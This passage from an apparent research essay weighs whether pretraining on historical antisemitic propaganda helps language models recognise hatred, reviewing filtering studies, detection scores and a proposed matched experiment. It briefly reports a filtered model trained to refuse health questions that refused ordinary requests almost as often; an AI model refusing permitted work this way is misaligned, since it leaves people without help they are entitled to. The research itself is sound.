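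Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject removed from its training data. They removed medicine, either by deleting whole documents or by hiding only the medical words and phrases. They then trained models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained on data with hidden phrases refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on data with deleted documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

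This seems to contradict the recognition hypothesis, since the better model had been trained on almost no medicine. Rathi and Radford explain that this model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. They expect toxicity to be different, because a filtered model still learns the words of a toxic sentence from harmless contexts. Every word in the accusation about the grain, for example, could also appear in a market report. The filtered models were also poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. A model trained on no text about antisemitism might likewise refuse to discuss both a pamphlet and a historian's chapter about it.

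*Deep Ignorance* fits this explanation, since its filter durably removed facts about biology rather than an attitude.

Raw exposure may not be the best way to teach a model to recognise hateful text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than filtering out discussion of misbehaving ones. Many of these documents show an AI considering a bad action and then rejecting it, which makes them more like an annotated pamphlet than an unannotated one. Timing may also matter. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models whose pretraining ended with 500 million tokens of either safety text or web text. Later tuning weakened refusals by 35.7 on one test in the model that ended with safety text, compared with 51.2 in the model that ended with web text.

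Machine-written hateful text may not be an adequate substitute for real documents in teaching a model to recognize hatred. *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (2025) found that models trained to clean up insults using machine-written examples did worse than one trained on human examples. The cause was repetition in the machine-written insults, with one language model using the same swear word more than 15,000 times.

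### How well current models recognise antisemitism

If models learn to recognize hateful text by reading it, current models should be fairly good at spotting antisemitism, because their web data contains plenty of it. Researchers usually measure this with an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The score combines the share of flagged posts that are antisemitic with the share of antisemitic posts that the model flags.

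*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested open models on 11,315 English tweets, 17% of them antisemitic. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.66. The models often flagged posts for an offensive word alone, including one in which "kikes" was a typo for "likes". They also misjudged quotations and news reports, much as filters misjudge historians' writing.

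Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026), in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, got better results on 803 German posts, with Google's Gemma 4 31B scoring 0.83. Better models don't explain all of the improvement, because Llama 3.3 70B, a close relative of the model that did best on the English tweets, scored up to 0.79 on the German posts. Llama 3.1 8B, whose family includes the model that labelled Pleias's historical passages, scored at most 0.56. Neither study tested the strongest current models, which would probably do better.

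Averages hide large differences between kinds of antisemitism. Wiedemann and Wehrend broke down the results for OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, and the categories most relevant to historical propaganda came out like this:

| Category | F1 | Antisemitic examples |
|---|---|---|
| Jewish power and conspiracy | 0.74 | 121 |
| Holocaust denial | 0.64 | 13 |
| Distortion of the Holocaust | 0.40 | 19 |
| Blood libel and child murder | 0.38 | 10 |
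| Jews as liars | 0.38 | 14 |
| Jews as foreigners | 0.16 | 6 |

Some of these groups are tiny, and people also found some categories hard. Two human coders agreed only weakly about "Jews as liars" but fairly well about Holocaust distortion, so the model's low score on distortion is a real weakness. The ADL's tests of chatbots had a more favourable result for traditional antisemitism, which the models rebutted better than anti-Zionist tropes, according to JNS. However, rebutting a claim in a chat is a different task from sorting posts.

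Coded language is harder for models, but giving them definitions helps. *IYKYK* (2025) describes an earlier test with a glossary of 300 dog whistles, terms that sound harmless to outsiders. A model explained their hidden meanings better when the prompt defined what a dog whistle is. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o failed to label one incident as antisemitic until they supplied definitions. Across their tests, definitions helped most with rhetoric such as classical tropes. In such cases the model probably already had much of the necessary knowledge, and more hateful training text might have added little.

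There is little evidence on historical language. Zhao, Siro and Hollink asked two models to identify contentious terms in old Dutch texts. On explicit cases, the models agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other. *Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs* (2026) tested models on badly scanned Slovene newspapers from around 1900. The best model judged neutral passages more reliably than positive or negative ones, which suggests it may struggle to identify hostility. Neither study tested models on antisemitic propaganda.

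None of this work shows that a model recognises antisemitism because of its training data. Patel and colleagues only speculate about a link. Two models did worse when the prompt added examples to a widely used definition of antisemitism, and neither mentioned that definition when asked to define the term. Patel and colleagues suggest that these models' corpora may have contained less about it. But a third model didn't mention the definition either, and it did better with the examples. Outsiders can't check this explanation because the developers haven't published their corpora. Testing models with open corpora, such as Olmo 3 or Apertus, would be a cheap way to start.

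### From forum posts to pamphlets

The main experiments measured toxicity with Perspective, which is poor at detecting hateful writing without crude language. Unlike a short, crude 4chan post, a historical pamphlet may argue for thirty pages, cite statistics and never use a slur. Steffen, Pustet and Mihaljević (2024) found in *Algorithms Against Antisemitism?* that Perspective gives many antisemitic texts very low toxicity scores. Longpre and colleagues' filters may therefore have left polite propaganda in the corpus. A steered model could also write that Jewish dealers had hidden the grain, and Perspective could still rate it harmless. The Toxigen prompts are subtle, which supports Li and colleagues' result, but Perspective still graded the answers.

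Steffen and colleagues also found that Perspective is biased against texts that use words for Jewish identity, so it can flag harmless ones. The 4chan model may have learned a similar association. Li and colleagues list the 50 tokens closest to a direction for toxicity in each model. The 4chan model's list includes "Jew" and "Jews", near words like "stupid" and "worst", while the clean model's list has neither. They calculated this direction separately from those they used for steering, but suppressing toxicity in such a model might still make it worse at discussing Jewish history, which they didn't test.

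The amounts also differ. The nine billion or so tokens of Open Culture that might promote racial hatred are less than half a percent of Common Corpus, while the smallest share of 4chan text that Li and colleagues added was 5%. But nine billion tokens is about four times the amount of 4chan text in their best mixture, and it is unclear whether the share or the absolute amount matters.

The recognition hypothesis therefore has decent support for crude abuse in small models, but it is still a guess, though a reasonable one, for historical propaganda. The habit hypothesis probably extends to propaganda better, since a base model learns to continue any kind of text, polite or not.

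### What matched training runs would have to measure

A direct test would train three models on corpora of equal size that share the same modern text. The first corpus would add propaganda from before 1945, the second would add ordinary articles from the same newspapers, and the third would add more modern text. The test needs the ordinary articles because old prose alone might change a model. All three models would then get the same post-training.

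Endorsement is the most obvious thing to measure. Researchers would ask about food shortages in polite modern language, request an editorial, and count how often each model blames Jews. They should run this test before and after post-training, and again after some harmless fine-tuning. Historians would have to grade the answers, because the toxicity classifier Perspective would not flag the politest accusations.

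The recognition test would have the models sort unfamiliar passages into propaganda, everyday prejudice and testimony. The passages should include accusations that were absent from training and forgeries such as the Jesuit oath. A model that flags every mention of Jews would misclassify the testimony.

Testing a model's historical knowledge requires separate questions, such as who spread an accusation, how its first readers understood it and what happened to the accused. A model could recognise a pamphlet as hateful without knowing these facts, and it could still repeat the accusation if it did know them.

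On a small scale, this would be cheap. Each of Li and colleagues' runs took at most 192 processor hours, so three runs on each corpus would take about 1,700 hours and cost some $3,500 at $2 an hour. With seven times the parameters and seven times the text, the cost would be 49 times as high, or about $170,000. At that size, a 10% share would require almost 16 billion tokens of propaganda, well above the estimate for all of Open Culture. Researchers would have to test smaller shares, which are also closer to what a real corpus contains.
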